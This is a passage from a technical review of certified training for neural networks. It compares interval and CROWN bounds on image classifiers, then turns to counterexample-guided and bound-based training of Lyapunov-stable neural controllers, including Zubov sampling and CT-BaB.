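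Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one kind of bound is always at least as tight as another, the best network for the tighter bounds certifies at least as many images as the best network for the looser ones. Yet training with one of the five kinds of bound, a hybrid that is strictly tighter than IBP, gave worse results than training with IBP, so gradient descent must have failed to find the better networks. The researchers propose two causes for this failure.

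One is discontinuity. CROWN usually sets the slope α of the line under an unstable ReLU to 1 if the ReLU's input range extends further above zero than below, and to 0 otherwise. Take the output ReLU(x + w) + 1 with x between −1 and 1. For any w from −1 to 1, its true minimum is 1. When w is zero or slightly negative, the slope is 0 and the lower bound is exactly 1. When w is slightly positive, the slope is 1 and the bound drops to w, which is close to 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. IBP gives a lower bound of 1 on both sides.

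The other cause is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move by an amount δ in a fixed direction, the IBP bound is piecewise linear in δ. The CROWN bound is a ratio of polynomials in δ, because CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from above by the line u(z − l)/(u − l), whose denominator contains the ReLU's input limits, l and u. With two hidden layers of M neurons each, the polynomials can have degree up to 6M², which is 6 million for M = 1,000 and 384 for M = 8. High-degree functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. These degrees are upper limits, and the graph for a Lyapunov condition contains several networks and the system's dynamics, but they suggest that the problem is milder for small controllers.

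Lee and colleagues (2021) had already blamed the loss's lack of smoothness. Jovanović's group object that Lee's theory assumes continuity, which most of the tighter bounds lack. They also tried to make the bounds continuous, but removing one discontinuity often loosened the bounds or introduced others, and none of the modified bounds beat IBP.

Later experiments show that the paradox depends strongly on the size of the ball. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) verified every network with branch-and-bound, regardless of the bounds used in training. On a small network for handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, IBP training beat CROWN training by 77.23 to 66.69 per cent. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, it was ahead by only 37.69 to 36.72 per cent. On a larger, five-layer network with the same ε, CROWN training with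 ordinary gradients beat IBP training by 53.16 to 45.36 per cent.

Balauca and colleagues then smoothed the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights, which removes its jumps. The less computationally demanding of their two versions averages the gradients of two perturbed copies of the network. On the five-layer network it raised the CROWN result to 54.91 per cent, the best of the methods they compared. At ε = 8/255, CROWN still did worse than plain IBP, with a small network certifying 22.19 per cent with smoothed CROWN and 25.72 per cent with IBP. CROWN was also too computationally demanding for the seven-layer network that most image studies use, which has about 17 million weights.

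CROWN-IBP follows the same pattern. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, it scored 57.11 per cent against IBP's 55.99 at ε = 2/255, but 32.59 against 35.28 at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues, who searched more widely for good training settings, found a larger lead at 2/255, with 60.94 per cent against 55.99. They got their best results at 2/255 by keeping the CROWN part of the bound until the end of training, but at 8/255 they had to phase it out.

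The paradox is not a good reason to train controllers on intervals, because CROWN's jumps occur only at unstable neurons, and splitting the region of interest leaves fewer of those in each box. Linear bounds also take little computation here, since the networks have tens of neurons. Shi and colleagues use them in CT-BaB, their method for training controllers against certified bounds. The image results make that choice plausible but can't confirm it, because a width of 2/255 in pixel values has no equivalent in angles and velocities.

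### Losses between adversarial and certified training

IBP over a full ball shrinks the weights so strongly that the network loses accuracy. Müller and colleagues (2023) reduced this effect with SABR, which uses PGD to find an image with high loss, then applies IBP only to a small box around it, with a radius equal to a chosen fraction of ε. The resulting bound does not hold for the whole ball, but this is acceptable during training because a verifier checks the finished network.

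De Palma and colleagues (2024) described a wider family, which they call expressive losses. A setting α moves such a loss continuously from the adversarial loss, at α = 0, to the certified loss, at α = 1. The simplest member, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average:

(1 − α) L_adv + α L_cert

The best weight on the certified loss term can be very small. In De Palma's experiments on CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP used a weight of α = 0.5 at ε = 8/255 but only 0.004 at 2/255. At 2/255, the networks averaged 79.87 per cent standard accuracy and 63.21 per cent certified accuracy, the share of images on which a verifier proves the network correct over the whole ball. The training also differed from plain adversarial training in other ways, so the certified term may not explain all of this result.

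De Palma also trained networks to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained network, a method called CC-Dist. The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. The CC-Dist figures are averages over six runs. The others come from Kaulen and colleagues, who report two settings for each method. The table shows the setting with the higher certified accuracy.

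| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.4 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 43.9 / 27.6 |

At small ε the mixed losses clearly improve on IBP. At ε = 8/255 they raise standard accuracy by a few points but certify no more images than IBP does. SortNet, a different kind of network, reaches 40.39 per cent certified accuracy at this ε, according to De Palma. Its architecture limits how fast the output can change, an idea that Wei and colleagues also use for controllers.

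All these figures make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because researchers in this field usually choose their training settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images, the results on the test images were almost always worse. Control avoids this problem because the verifier checks the whole region from which the training states are drawn.

SABR's shortcut of using a small box and ignoring the rest of the ball is also less necessary in control, because splitting a region of interest produces small boxes that together cover all of it. Mixing in an adversarial loss should transfer to control, because PGD finds real violations with little computation, and Shi and colleagues include such a term. Given the success of α = 0.004, adding a small certified term to training on counterexamples might also make a controller much easier to verify.

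### One region instead of many balls

An image classifier's guarantee covers only balls around particular images. Each ball has its own proof, so a network certified on 64 per cent of test images is useful on those images even if the rest fail certification. A stability proof has to cover the whole sublevel set, because a trajectory that starts in the set may pass through any part of it. A single state that violates the Lyapunov condition can therefore invalidate the guarantee for the others, and the researcher then has to retrain or find a smaller sublevel set that satisfies the condition.

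The region of interest is also far too large for a single bound to be useful. Image training starts with balls of radius ε = 0 and enlarges them, so the bounds are informative from the beginning. For a controller, training can make the bounds informative by cutting the region into boxes. If it keeps cutting, the boxes shrink during training, so the schedule for increasing ε has no direct counterpart, although one could start with a small region of interest and expand it.

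An image that the verifier can't settle in the allotted time counts as a failure, but a control verifier can often split the remaining boxes until it proves them. Training for control can therefore stop while some bounds are still too loose, as long as the number of further splits needed is manageable.

### Physics inside the bound

Training can change the weights in every layer of a plain image classifier, and those weights determine most of the looseness in the bounds. For a Lyapunov condition, the verifier also has to bound the system's dynamics, which training cannot change. The looseness this adds can make interval bounds misleading as a training loss.

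For example, let the single integrator be x′ = x + 0.1u with V = x² as before, but let the controller be u = −kx, where training adjusts the gain k. The true next state is (1 − 0.1k)x. With k = 0 the state never moves. As k rises to 10, the state shrinks faster, and at k = 10 it reaches zero in one step.

On a box from −b to b, IBP finds that 0.1u lies between −0.1kb and 0.1kb. It adds this range to that of x and concludes that V(x′) is at most

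(1 + 0.1k)²b²

For non-negative gains, the interval bound is lowest at k = 0, so gradient descent on it weakens the controller until it does nothing. IBP ignores the dependence of u on x, so its bound allows for commands that push the state outward. CROWN keeps that dependence, and its bound, (1 − 0.1k)²b², falls as k rises to 10, so gradient descent on it strengthens the controller.

Splitting also helps interval bounds. On a box from a to b with both ends positive, the upper interval limit on x′ is b − 0.1ka. A larger gain k lowers this limit, so the gradient now points in the right direction. Interval training might therefore work in control once the boxes are narrow and lie on one side of the equilibrium, but its success on images is not evidence that it would work on wide boxes.

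### Without labels

Labels limit how far certified training can simplify an image classifier. If all the weights shrink to zero, every class gets the same score, and with ten classes the loss is ln 10, about 2.3. To get a lower loss, the network has to tell the classes apart. If training pushes the weights too hard toward zero, standard accuracy falls, and researchers can see the drop immediately.

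Stability training has no labels, and it chooses the controller and the Lyapunov function together. Pushing the bounds down too hard can result in a small certified ROA, and Shi and colleagues add a loss term to prevent this. It could also make the controller sluggish, as the interval bound does in the single-integrator example. The Lyapunov condition limits this, but a small κ allows very slow convergence. With κ = 0.01, V may take 459 steps to fall to one per cent of its starting value, or about 23 seconds at 0.05 seconds per step.

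The pressure is at least easier to remove in control. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so wider margins keep lowering the loss even after an image is certified. A loss based on g can drop to zero on a box once the bound proves the condition there with a small margin.

Shi and colleagues mainly compare methods by verification time and the size of the certified ROA, neither of which would show that a controller converges slowly. In image classification, Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing one trained network per method is misleading when each method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. They trained networks with many settings of each method and compared the best combinations of the two accuracies, which made the recent gains look smaller, especially at large ε. A controller's designer can similarly accept a smaller ROA or slower convergence to make verification easier,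 so a comparison of stability methods should cover several settings of each.

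## How does training on counterexamples, with verification afterwards, work?

Researchers can train a controller without computing certified bounds. They search for states that violate the Lyapunov condition, adjust the weights until the search finds no more, and then run a verifier. This method is the equivalent in control of adversarial training for images, and certified training has to improve on it to justify the extra computation.

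### Search and update

Write θ for all the trainable weights, including those of the controller, of V and of the observer if there is one. Training should make the largest violation in the region of interest B as small as possible:

minimise over θ: max g(x) over all x in B

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) replaces this problem with two alternating steps. An inner search keeps the weights fixed and looks for states where g is positive. An outer update adds those states to a training set and runs gradient descent on the total violation over the set. Old counterexamples stay in the set because a weight change that removes the violation at one state can cause a violation at another.

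If the loop stops because an exact solver found no violation, the condition holds. PGD can miss violations, so the condition may still fail when PGD finds none.

### Exact solvers inside the loop

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, searched for counterexamples with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. Their systems run in continuous time, with ẋ = f(x), so V must have a negative rate of change ∇V(x)·f(x) instead of a drop per step. The formula is satisfied by any state outside a tiny ball around the equilibrium at which V is not positive or not falling. If the solver, dReal, reports no solution, none exists. It allows a small numerical tolerance, so a solution it reports may be spurious, but a spurious solution only adds a training point. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar loop that also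 adds random points from the neighbourhood of each counterexample, so one solver call yields many training states.

On all four of Chang and colleagues' benchmarks, the solver took less than a tenth as long as the gradient descent. But their controllers were almost always linear, and Yang and colleagues point out that SMT solvers reach their limits when one formula combines a neural controller, the dynamics, the sensors, an observer and V.

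In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), Dai, Landry and colleagues trained neural controllers on counterexamples found by a mixed-integer solver. They first fitted a neural network to the physics, so that the controller, the physics and V were all piecewise linear. The solver uses a binary variable for each leaky ReLU to record which side of zero its input is on, so it can maximise the violation of the Lyapunov conditions exactly. It returns the worst state in the box and other violating states it found along the way.

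They compared the usual CEGIS update with a min-max update that keeps no training set. After each solve, the min-max update differentiates the maximum violation with respect to the weights, holding the binary variables at their optimal values. It needs a new solve for every gradient step, and on a pendulum it averaged 224 seconds, against 8.4 for CEGIS. On a planar quadrotor the two took about the same time, 1,005 and 948 seconds. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, CEGIS had not finished after five days, while the min-max update took about 66 hours.

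Dai and colleagues suspect that CEGIS overfits, removing violations at the stored states but causing large ones elsewhere. A few states can represent a two-dimensional box but not a twelve-dimensional one. On the planar quadrotor, the CEGIS loss fluctuated wildly while the min-max loss fell steadily. Dai and colleagues call the comparison of the two methods inconclusive. It includes only three runs on the largest system, and the averages exclude two CEGIS runs that timed out on the planar quadrotor.

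The min-max update trains on the true maximum over the whole box, so there is no looseness to reduce. Certified training instead uses an upper bound on that maximum, which takes much less computation. The time needed to solve for the exact maximum can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The boxes in the timing comparison were small, and training on a larger one took a day for the planar quadrotor. The solver also limited how accurately the physics could be modeled. For the 12-dimensional quadrotor, a closer approximation would have required a network too large to solve. The proof therefore applies only to the approximate system, and V could rise along trajectories simulated with the original equations.

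Wu and colleagues called the solver less often. They ran many updates on violations found by PGD before checking the result with a mixed-integer solver. They included any violation the solver found in every later update, but stored PGD's violations in a buffer and drew a random sample from it for each update. When they used only the solver to find counterexamples, pendulum training took more than 300 seconds instead of about 8, and the success rate fell from 100 to 80 per cent. On path tracking, only 10 per cent of runs succeeded. The solver's counterexamples may have been no worse than PGD's, since the pendulum runs had a limit of 600 seconds and slow searches left time for fewer updates.

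One optional term in their loss already used a certified bound. When the Lyapunov network had no bias terms, as with the cart-pole, they computed a lower bound on V over the whole region with alpha,beta-CROWN and penalised negative values. This term only helps make V positive. They still trained on individual states to make V decrease, which is harder to achieve.

### Training with PGD alone

Yang and colleagues removed the solver from the training loop. At the start of each round, they sample points on the boundary of the box and use PGD to move them along it towards lower values of V. They then set the threshold ρ to the lowest value found, multiplied by a factor γ. With γ = 1, the sublevel set would just touch the boundary, so they choose γ above 1 to let the box cut off part of the set. PGD may miss the lowest point on the boundary, but this doesn't invalidate the proof, because the verifier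 later checks whichever ρ is used.

Next they sample states inside the box and use PGD to move them towards larger violations, measured by σ(g) with an adjustable weight on the terms for leaving the box. Wherever the condition holds, σ(g) is flat at zero and gives PGD no gradient to follow. PGD can therefore only enlarge violations that the random sample has already found, unless the implementation drops the ReLUs during the search. This makes a large batch of starting points important, and a GPU can process one quickly.

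The violating states go into the training set, and several passes of gradient descent over the set follow. The loss is

L = Σ σ(g(x_adv)) + c₁ Σ σ(V(x_cand)/ρ − 1) + c₂‖θ‖₁ + c₃ L_obs

where x_adv runs over the stored counterexamples and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are fixed weights.

The c₁ term enlarges the certified ROA. The volume of the sublevel set has no closed-form expression, so Yang and colleagues choose candidate states x_cand that they want the set to contain. A candidate adds to the loss only while V(x_cand) exceeds ρ. Rescaling V rescales ρ by the same factor, so it does not change this term.

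Irregularly scattered candidates can pull the set's shape in conflicting directions and make the Lyapunov condition harder to satisfy. Yang and colleagues therefore start with candidates on a single level set of a reference Lyapunov function. This function comes from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard optimal controller for the system linearised at its equilibrium. Once the trained set is reasonably large, they can pick new candidates just outside it.

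The c₂ term adds up the absolute values of the weights to make later verification easier. The c₃ term, used only under output feedback, measures how far the observer's estimate of the next state is from the true next state, averaged over random states and errors in the box. Without this term, training easily diverged and the observer became unstable.

Training starts with a small box and gradually enlarges it to the full region of interest. This makes the problem easier at first, since even a simple controller usually works near the equilibrium. Dai and colleagues did the same for their pendulum, starting each larger box from the networks trained on the previous one.

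The verifier runs only after training has ended. The procedure finds the two end points for bisection by multiplying or dividing the candidate ρ from training by a fixed factor. Yang and colleagues describe this phase as running the computationally demanding verification once, but it includes many verifier runs.

### What supports the claim that PGD is enough

Yang and colleagues claim that this search, which takes little compute, is enough to guide training when combined with the extra loss terms. Their evidence is that the verifier proved the resulting controllers stable for the pendulum, path tracking and the planar quadrotor with state feedback, and for the pendulum and the lidar quadrotor with output feedback. These results show that training does not need an exact solver for these systems.

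The experiments do not show how much PGD itself contributed, because none of them used a solver to supply the counterexamples under the same loss and formulation. The formulation clearly mattered, because under the older whole-box condition PGD kept finding violations on both quadrotors. Wu and colleagues' experiment without PGD comes closest to a controlled comparison, and it favours PGD, but mainly because their solver was slow.

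Yang and colleagues also cite two works with similar observations from image classification. One of them, by De Palma and colleagues in 2022, adds a penalty based on interval bounds to adversarial training, so it is not evidence for adversarial search alone.

### No violations left, and still no proof

Once every stored state satisfies the condition, the violation term in the loss and its gradient are both zero. The term then does nothing to increase the margin by which the condition holds, even though a verifier with loose bounds needs that margin to prove the condition.

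The one-dimensional single integrator shows how much this can matter. Let the controller be u = −kx, with V = x² and κ = 0.1. Then V(x′) − 0.9V(x) equals −mx², where

m = 0.9 − (1 − 0.1k)²

The condition holds when m is zero or more, which is the case once the gain k reaches about 0.513. If training starts at k = 0, training on counterexamples increases k until it passes 0.513. The loss is then zero, so k stops changing.

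On a box from a to b, the linear bound with a midpoint tangent is −ma² + 0.225(b − a)², so a smaller margin m requires narrower boxes. The table gives the number of boxes that cover the states from 0.01 to 1.

| Gain k | Margin m | Violation loss | Largest provable b/a | Fewest boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 1.63 | 10 |
| 0.561 | 0.009 | 0 | 1.20 | 26 |
| 0.518 | 0.0009 | 0 | 1.06 | 76 |
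| 0.513 | 0 | 0 | none | no number is enough |

None of these four controllers has a violation, so no search can find one. But the verifier needs almost eight times as many boxes at k = 0.518 as at k = 1, and the factor would be larger in higher dimensions.

Requiring a margin during training helps. Wu and colleagues penalise V(x′) − V(x) + η, where η is a small number that can be set above zero. They also keep states that nearly violate the condition, along with those that violate it. Training with a larger κ than the verifier uses would have a similar effect.

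A margin does not remove the looseness that comes from the weights. Losses at sampled states depend only on the network's outputs, so they are the same whether a network computes x directly or as 3x − 2x, even though the second network has a wider interval bound. In Yang and colleagues' loss, only the weight-norm term favours the network with the tighter bound.

### Starting from an estimate of the true region of attraction

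According to *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), CEGIS can usually only refine a controller and Lyapunov function that already nearly work. Earlier methods therefore depended on carefully tuned starting points, often an LQR controller, and researchers had to choose the box themselves. Li and colleagues add a first stage that finds both the starting point and the box. They study continuous-time systems.

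The first stage uses a theorem by Vladimir Zubov about a special Lyapunov function W. It is 0 at the equilibrium and approaches 1 at the edge of the true ROA, so it marks the whole region, whereas a sublevel set of an ordinary Lyapunov function may cover only part of it. One such function is

W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖φ(t, x)‖ᵖ dt)

where φ(t, x) is the state at time t after a start at x, the integral runs over all future time, the equilibrium is at zero, and a and p are positive constants. The integral adds up the distance from the equilibrium along the trajectory. If the system settles quickly enough, the integral is finite and W is below 1. If it never settles, the integral is infinite and W is 1.

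For example, the system ẋ = −x + x³ converges to zero if it starts between −1 and 1 and diverges if it starts with |x| > 1. With a = 1 and p = 2, the integral gives W(x) = x²/(2 − x²), which is 0 at x = 0 and reaches 1 at x = ±1. The set where W < 0.99 is approximately |x| < 0.9975, so it contains almost the whole ROA.

Li and colleagues train V to resemble W. Differentiating W along a trajectory gives an equation that it must satisfy at every state:

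∇W(x)·f(x) = −a(1 + W(x))(1 − W(x))‖x‖ᵖ

One loss term penalises the error in this equation. Another compares V(x) with a value computed from a short simulation. This value combines the distance accumulated over the first fraction of a second with V at the end point, which accounts for the rest. About 50 steps of one millisecond are often enough, so training doesn't have to follow a trajectory until it converges. Further terms keep V near 0 at the equilibrium and near 1 on the boundary of a box twice the size of the current one. A separate term trains the controller to make V fall faster, with V's gradient held fixed.

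The training states have to come from both sides of the estimated boundary. The sublevel set can collapse towards the equilibrium if all the states are outside it, and nothing makes it grow if they are all inside. Random sampling rarely provides this mixture in higher dimensions. For the cart-pole, the final ROA fills less than 1 per cent of the box, so almost every random state lies outside it. Li and colleagues therefore use PGD here to balance the training data rather than to find violations. They move one batch of states to where V is below a threshold close to 1 and another to where V is as close to 1 as possible.

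The box grows along with the estimate. At regular intervals, Li and colleagues simulate trajectories from inside the current sublevel set and stretch the box to contain every state visited by the trajectories that converge. They then enlarge it slightly in all directions. The cart-pole's box grew from 0.4 on either side in each coordinate to 4.8, 3.6, 13.2 and 13.2. Yang and colleagues also enlarge the box during training, but towards a final size chosen beforehand.

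### The counterexample phase

CEGIS then repairs the violations that remain. The search moves states by PGD towards larger values of

min{∇V(x)·f(x), V(x) − c₁, c₂ − V(x)}

which is positive only where V is rising and lies between a small threshold c₁ and a larger one c₂. Unlike σ(g), this function has a slope even where the condition holds, so a search that starts at a satisfactory state can still move towards the weakest one nearby. The update penalises positive values of ∇V·f at the stored states. The training set has a maximum size, and when it is full, only the worst violations stay. Extra terms hold V near its earlier value at the equilibrium and near 1 on the boundary of the box, so that the repairs do not distort the sublevel set.

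Li and colleagues tested what each part contributes on the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor. After the first stage alone, all sampled trajectories converged in every run, but PGD found violations in every run. Convergence in simulation is therefore weak evidence that V is a valid Lyapunov function. With the counterexample phase added, all runs passed the PGD check, and formal verification succeeded on all the cart-pole runs. With random sampling in the first stage, or with CEGIS alone, no run passed even the simulation test. The failure of CEGIS alone shows that it depends heavily on its starting point. CEGIS might still work from an LQR controller, and counterexample training did work without the Zubov stage on Yang and colleagues' planar quadrotor.

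### A verifier for continuous time

In continuous time, the verifier has to bound ∇V(x)·f(x), which contains the derivatives of the Lyapunov network. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², a bell-shaped curve. Existing tools could bound it by combining their linear bounds for tanh and for the square, but the result was very loose. Li and colleagues bound the curve directly, with chords and tangents chosen according to its curvature, as for sine. When the input range includes both the peak, where the curve bends downward, and a tail, where it bends upward, they choose the tangent points so that the lines do not cross the curve. With these changes, alpha,beta-CROWN verified the cart-pole controller, for which dReal returned no answer.

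They also replaced bisection with a method that adjusts the region during verification. Their proof covers only the shell where V lies between c₁ and c₂, and the core inside it took up less than 0.1 per cent of the certified set on the systems they verified. During branch-and-bound, the verifier runs PGD on the unresolved box with the worst bound. If PGD finds a violation, the verifier raises c₁ or lowers c₂ just enough to exclude it and continues. Boxes that have already passed remain valid because the set of states to check only shrinks. The same idea would work for Yang and colleagues' condition, since lowering ρ can only lower g.

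Only a real violation moves the thresholds, so loose bounds cannot shrink the certified region of attraction as they can in bisection. Loose bounds can still prevent the run from finishing.

In both training stages used by Li and colleagues, every loss term depends on sampled states or short simulated trajectories rather than certified bounds. The loss also has no penalty on the size of the weights, so training encourages verifiability only by removing violations that PGD can find.

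Their controllers for three six-dimensional systems (PVTOL, the planar quadrotor and a ducted-fan aircraft) passed a strong PGD search, but the verifier could not prove the full condition for any of them. For the planar quadrotor, it proved only that trajectories starting where V is at most 0.2 never leave that set, and this took more than two days. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the search missed violations. Even after prolonged counterexample training, longer PGD runs with more restarts often found new ones, although more than a million simulated trajectories all converged.

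The lack of certified bounds in training is only one possible reason for the failed proofs. Li and colleagues blame the products in ∇V·f, which linear bounds approximate poorly and which do not arise in this form in discrete time. Another possible reason is that their regions are much larger. In their planar quadrotor example, the final box has about 1.6 million times the volume of the one that Yang and colleagues verified. There may also be real violations that are too small for PGD to find, so it remains open whether the condition holds for these three systems.

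## How is a controller trained directly against certified bounds?

Counterexample training stops changing the weights once no stored state violates the condition, even if the verifier's bounds are still far above zero. CT-BaB includes the bounds in the loss, so the weights keep changing until the bounds prove the condition. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024) presented the first version of the method and tested it only on state feedback. Shi and colleagues added output feedback in a version published in June 2026.

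### A loss over boxes

Training starts by cutting the region of interest into boxes that together cover it. Each box serves as one training example, as an image does for a classifier. For every box in a batch, CT-BaB computes a certified bound ḡ on the violation function g. It then updates the controller and V together to lower

L = mean σ(ḡ(box) + η) + λ max σ(g(x_adv) + η) + L_ROA

Here σ is the ReLU, η is a small margin, x_adv is the worst state that PGD finds in a box, and λ is a fixed weight. L_ROA keeps the certified ROA from shrinking to almost nothing.

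The ReLU stops boxes that pass easily from making up for boxes that fail. If three boxes have bounds of −0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, their plain average is slightly negative, although two of them are still unproved. With the ReLU, and leaving η aside, the average is 0.1, all from the two unproved boxes. Taking the mean also lets every unproved box influence the update, whereas Dai and colleagues' min-max update depends only on the worst state.

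In the loss as printed, the margin η affects only boxes outside the sublevel set S, where the loss penalizes values of V below ρ + η. Inside S, g is never negative, so a valid bound on a box that overlaps S cannot be below zero, and the loss on that box cannot fall below η. Once the bound is exactly zero, the remaining η is a constant with no gradient.

Inside S, the margin comes from the looseness of the bound. A loose bound reaches zero only if the decrease in V exceeds what the condition requires by at least the amount of looseness.

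Nothing constrains V outside the region of interest, so training could lower the violation by sending the next state x′ to a point outside the region where V happens to be small. Shi and colleagues therefore treat V(x′) as at least ρ + η whenever x′ lies outside. Since V is below ρ for every state in S, leaving the region always counts as a violation of more than η, in addition to the terms in g that measure how far outside x′ lies.

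### The search term and its small weight

The middle term of the loss penalises violations at individual states, as counterexample training does. Shi and colleagues include it because removing the violations that a search can find is easier than proving that none exist. The term should quickly produce a controller with few violations, which training on the bounds can then make provable. It also matters for boxes still unproven when training ends, because the final verifier can split them further but will succeed only if they contain no violation.

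Shi and colleagues run ten PGD steps in each box, with a step size of a quarter of the box, so the search can cross the box several times. The search term can matter even though they set its weight, λ, to only 0.0001, because a batch contains 30,000 boxes and each has a weight of about 0.00003 in the mean. If the maximum runs over the batch, as the formula suggests, the worst state found by PGD has three times the weight of any single box.

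The certified term still dominates because many boxes contribute to it at once. For the state-feedback quadrotor in the first version, CROWN could not prove 11.8 per cent of the boxes at the end of training, or about 3,500 per batch. The search term can matter only when almost every box is proved, or when one violation is much larger than the rest.

The opposite balance worked best on small image perturbations, where the adversarial loss had nearly all the weight. Such a small λ is reasonable here because the bound on a box is at least as large as any violation in it, so driving the bounds down to zero also removes the violations. But training then depends on the bounds to move the weights in a useful direction. Shi and colleagues use the same λ for every system, so their main results don't show whether giving the search term more weight would help.

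### Why an almost empty region would pass

Because a box passes whenever V is at least ρ throughout it, training can lower the loss by raising V until S is tiny.

The one-dimensional single integrator shows how this happens. Let x′ = x + 0.1u and u = −x, with κ = 0.1, ρ = 1 and V = cx². Training can adjust the scale c. On the box from 0.5 to 0.7, interval arithmetic gives upper bounds of 1 − 0.25c for ρ − V(x) and 0.1975c for the violation in the step. The bound on g is the smaller of these two bounds.

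With c = 3 the two bounds are 0.25 and about 0.59, so the gradient acts on the first and raises c. At c = 4, V is at least 1 throughout the box, so the box lies outside S and passes even though the controller has not changed. At c = 10,000, S contains only the states within 0.01 of the equilibrium, and every box further out passes even if the controller pushes the system away from the equilibrium.

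With c = 1, the bounds are 0.75 and 0.1975, and the gradient acts on the step instead. The gradient can improve the controller, but it also lowers c, which makes the violation smaller without removing it.

To counter the collapse of S, Shi and colleagues draw n states x_i at random from the region of interest at each training step and add

L_ROA = (λ_ρ / n) Σ σ(V(x_i) − ρ + η)

whenever the share of these states with V below ρ is less than a target r. Once the share reaches r, the whole term switches off. They fix ρ at 1 during training. This costs no generality, since multiplying V and ρ by the same number leaves S unchanged, and it avoids the repeated search for ρ along the boundary that Yang and colleagues use.

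Both versions of the paper print V(x_i) + ρ − η inside the ReLU. According to the accompanying text, the term penalises states where V exceeds ρ − η, which requires V(x_i) − ρ + η instead. With ρ = 1, the printed sum is positive at every state, so minimising it would lower V everywhere, including at states already in S. The printed signs are probably a misprint, but only the released code can confirm which formula produced the results.

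The difference may be small in practice, because both formulas lower V at states outside S and both switch off at the same share. With a quadratic V, a state ten times closer to the equilibrium contributes only a hundredth as much to the gradient, so the extra effect of states deep inside S would be weak.

The ROA term doesn't guarantee that the certified ROA will fill the target share of the region of interest. For the quadrotor, Shi and colleagues set this share, r, to 0.1, but the certified ROA in the first version had a volume of 54.39, at most about 2 per cent of the region. They lowered ρ to 0.9 for the final verification, which explains only a small part of the shortfall. The ROA term must have stayed active throughout training, so the balance between it and the certified term determined the size of the ROA.

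That balance can fail, as it did in a quadrotor run where Shi and colleagues used a fixed grid of boxes and never split them during training. By the end, S had shrunk to a volume of 0.08. CROWN proved 99.95 per cent of the boxes, compared with 88.18 per cent for the full method, but almost all of them passed because they lay outside S. Among the boxes that CROWN could not place outside S, it proved only 38.29 per cent. Giving the ROA term more weight did not fix this, because training then failed to converge and PGD found many violations. The share of proved boxes is therefore a poor measure of progress unless it excludes boxes outside S.

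### Computing and differentiating the bound

CT-BaB bounds the whole computation graph at once, including the controller, the physics, both copies of V and the final minimum. As in CROWN-IBP, it uses interval bound propagation to compute the input ranges of the hidden neurons, then runs CROWN backward from g to the state.

The backward pass produces an upper bound on g that is linear in the state, with a slope s_i in each coordinate and a constant q. If the box has centre p and width w_i in coordinate i, the largest value of this linear function in the box is

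ḡ = q + Σ s_i p_i + ½ Σ |s_i| w_i

Shi and colleagues compute ḡ and its gradient with auto_LiRPA, a library whose documented purposes include optimising a network's parameters to shape its bounds.

The gradient of ḡ contains information that the gradient of a loss at a single state lacks. The upper line for an unstable ReLU depends on the ends of its input range, which depend on the weights of the earlier layers. Gradient descent can therefore lower the bound by narrowing this range or moving it to one side of zero. It can also reduce the slopes s_i, most strongly in coordinates where the box is wide.

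Efficiency is one of two reasons Shi and colleagues give for using intervals in the hidden layers. With batches of 30,000 boxes and up to 15,000 training steps, a run may compute 450 million bounds, not counting the trial bounds that CT-BaB uses to decide where to split. auto_LiRPA's documentation uses the same combination of interval and backward bounds, called IBP+backward, in its example commands for certified language models.

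Their second reason is that the loss may be easier to optimise, for which they cite Lee et al. and Jovanović et al. This argument is weaker for such small networks. The mix also keeps CROWN's jumps, because the final pass still chooses a lower line for each unstable ReLU.

Intervals may also help by causing training to shrink redundant weights. CROWN cancels terms that depend on the same state, so it gives the same bound whether a linear layer computes x directly or as 3x − 2x, and training against that bound does not shrink the redundant weights. Intervals do not cancel these terms, so if such a layer comes before a ReLU, the redundant weights widen the ReLU's input range and loosen CROWN's linear bounds on it. The gradient then shrinks the weights, much as it does in pure interval training, while the final CROWN pass still tracks how the command depends on the state.

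### Settings

Shi and colleagues keep most settings the same across systems and tune only the target share r, which they make as large as they can while training still works.

| Setting | First version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes per batch | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Margin η | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Weight λ of the search term | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| PGD steps | 10 | 10 |
| Weight λ_ρ of the ROA term | 0.1 | 0.1 |
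| Target share r, pendulum and path tracking | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Target share r, quadrotors | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.005 (path tracking 0.02) | 0.005 |

The rate κ at which V must fall has more effect on what the proof guarantees. In the first version, Shi and colleagues set κ to 0.001 for the pendulum and path tracking. At that rate, V may take 4,603 steps, or about 230 seconds, to fall to one per cent of its starting value.

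For the quadrotor they set κ to 0, following Yang and colleagues. The condition then requires only that V not rise. Even a system that never moves meets this condition, so the condition alone proves that the quadrotor stays in S but not that it converges to the equilibrium. Verifying that V strictly decreases away from x* would establish more, but g with κ = 0 does not require this.

### The mechanism on one box

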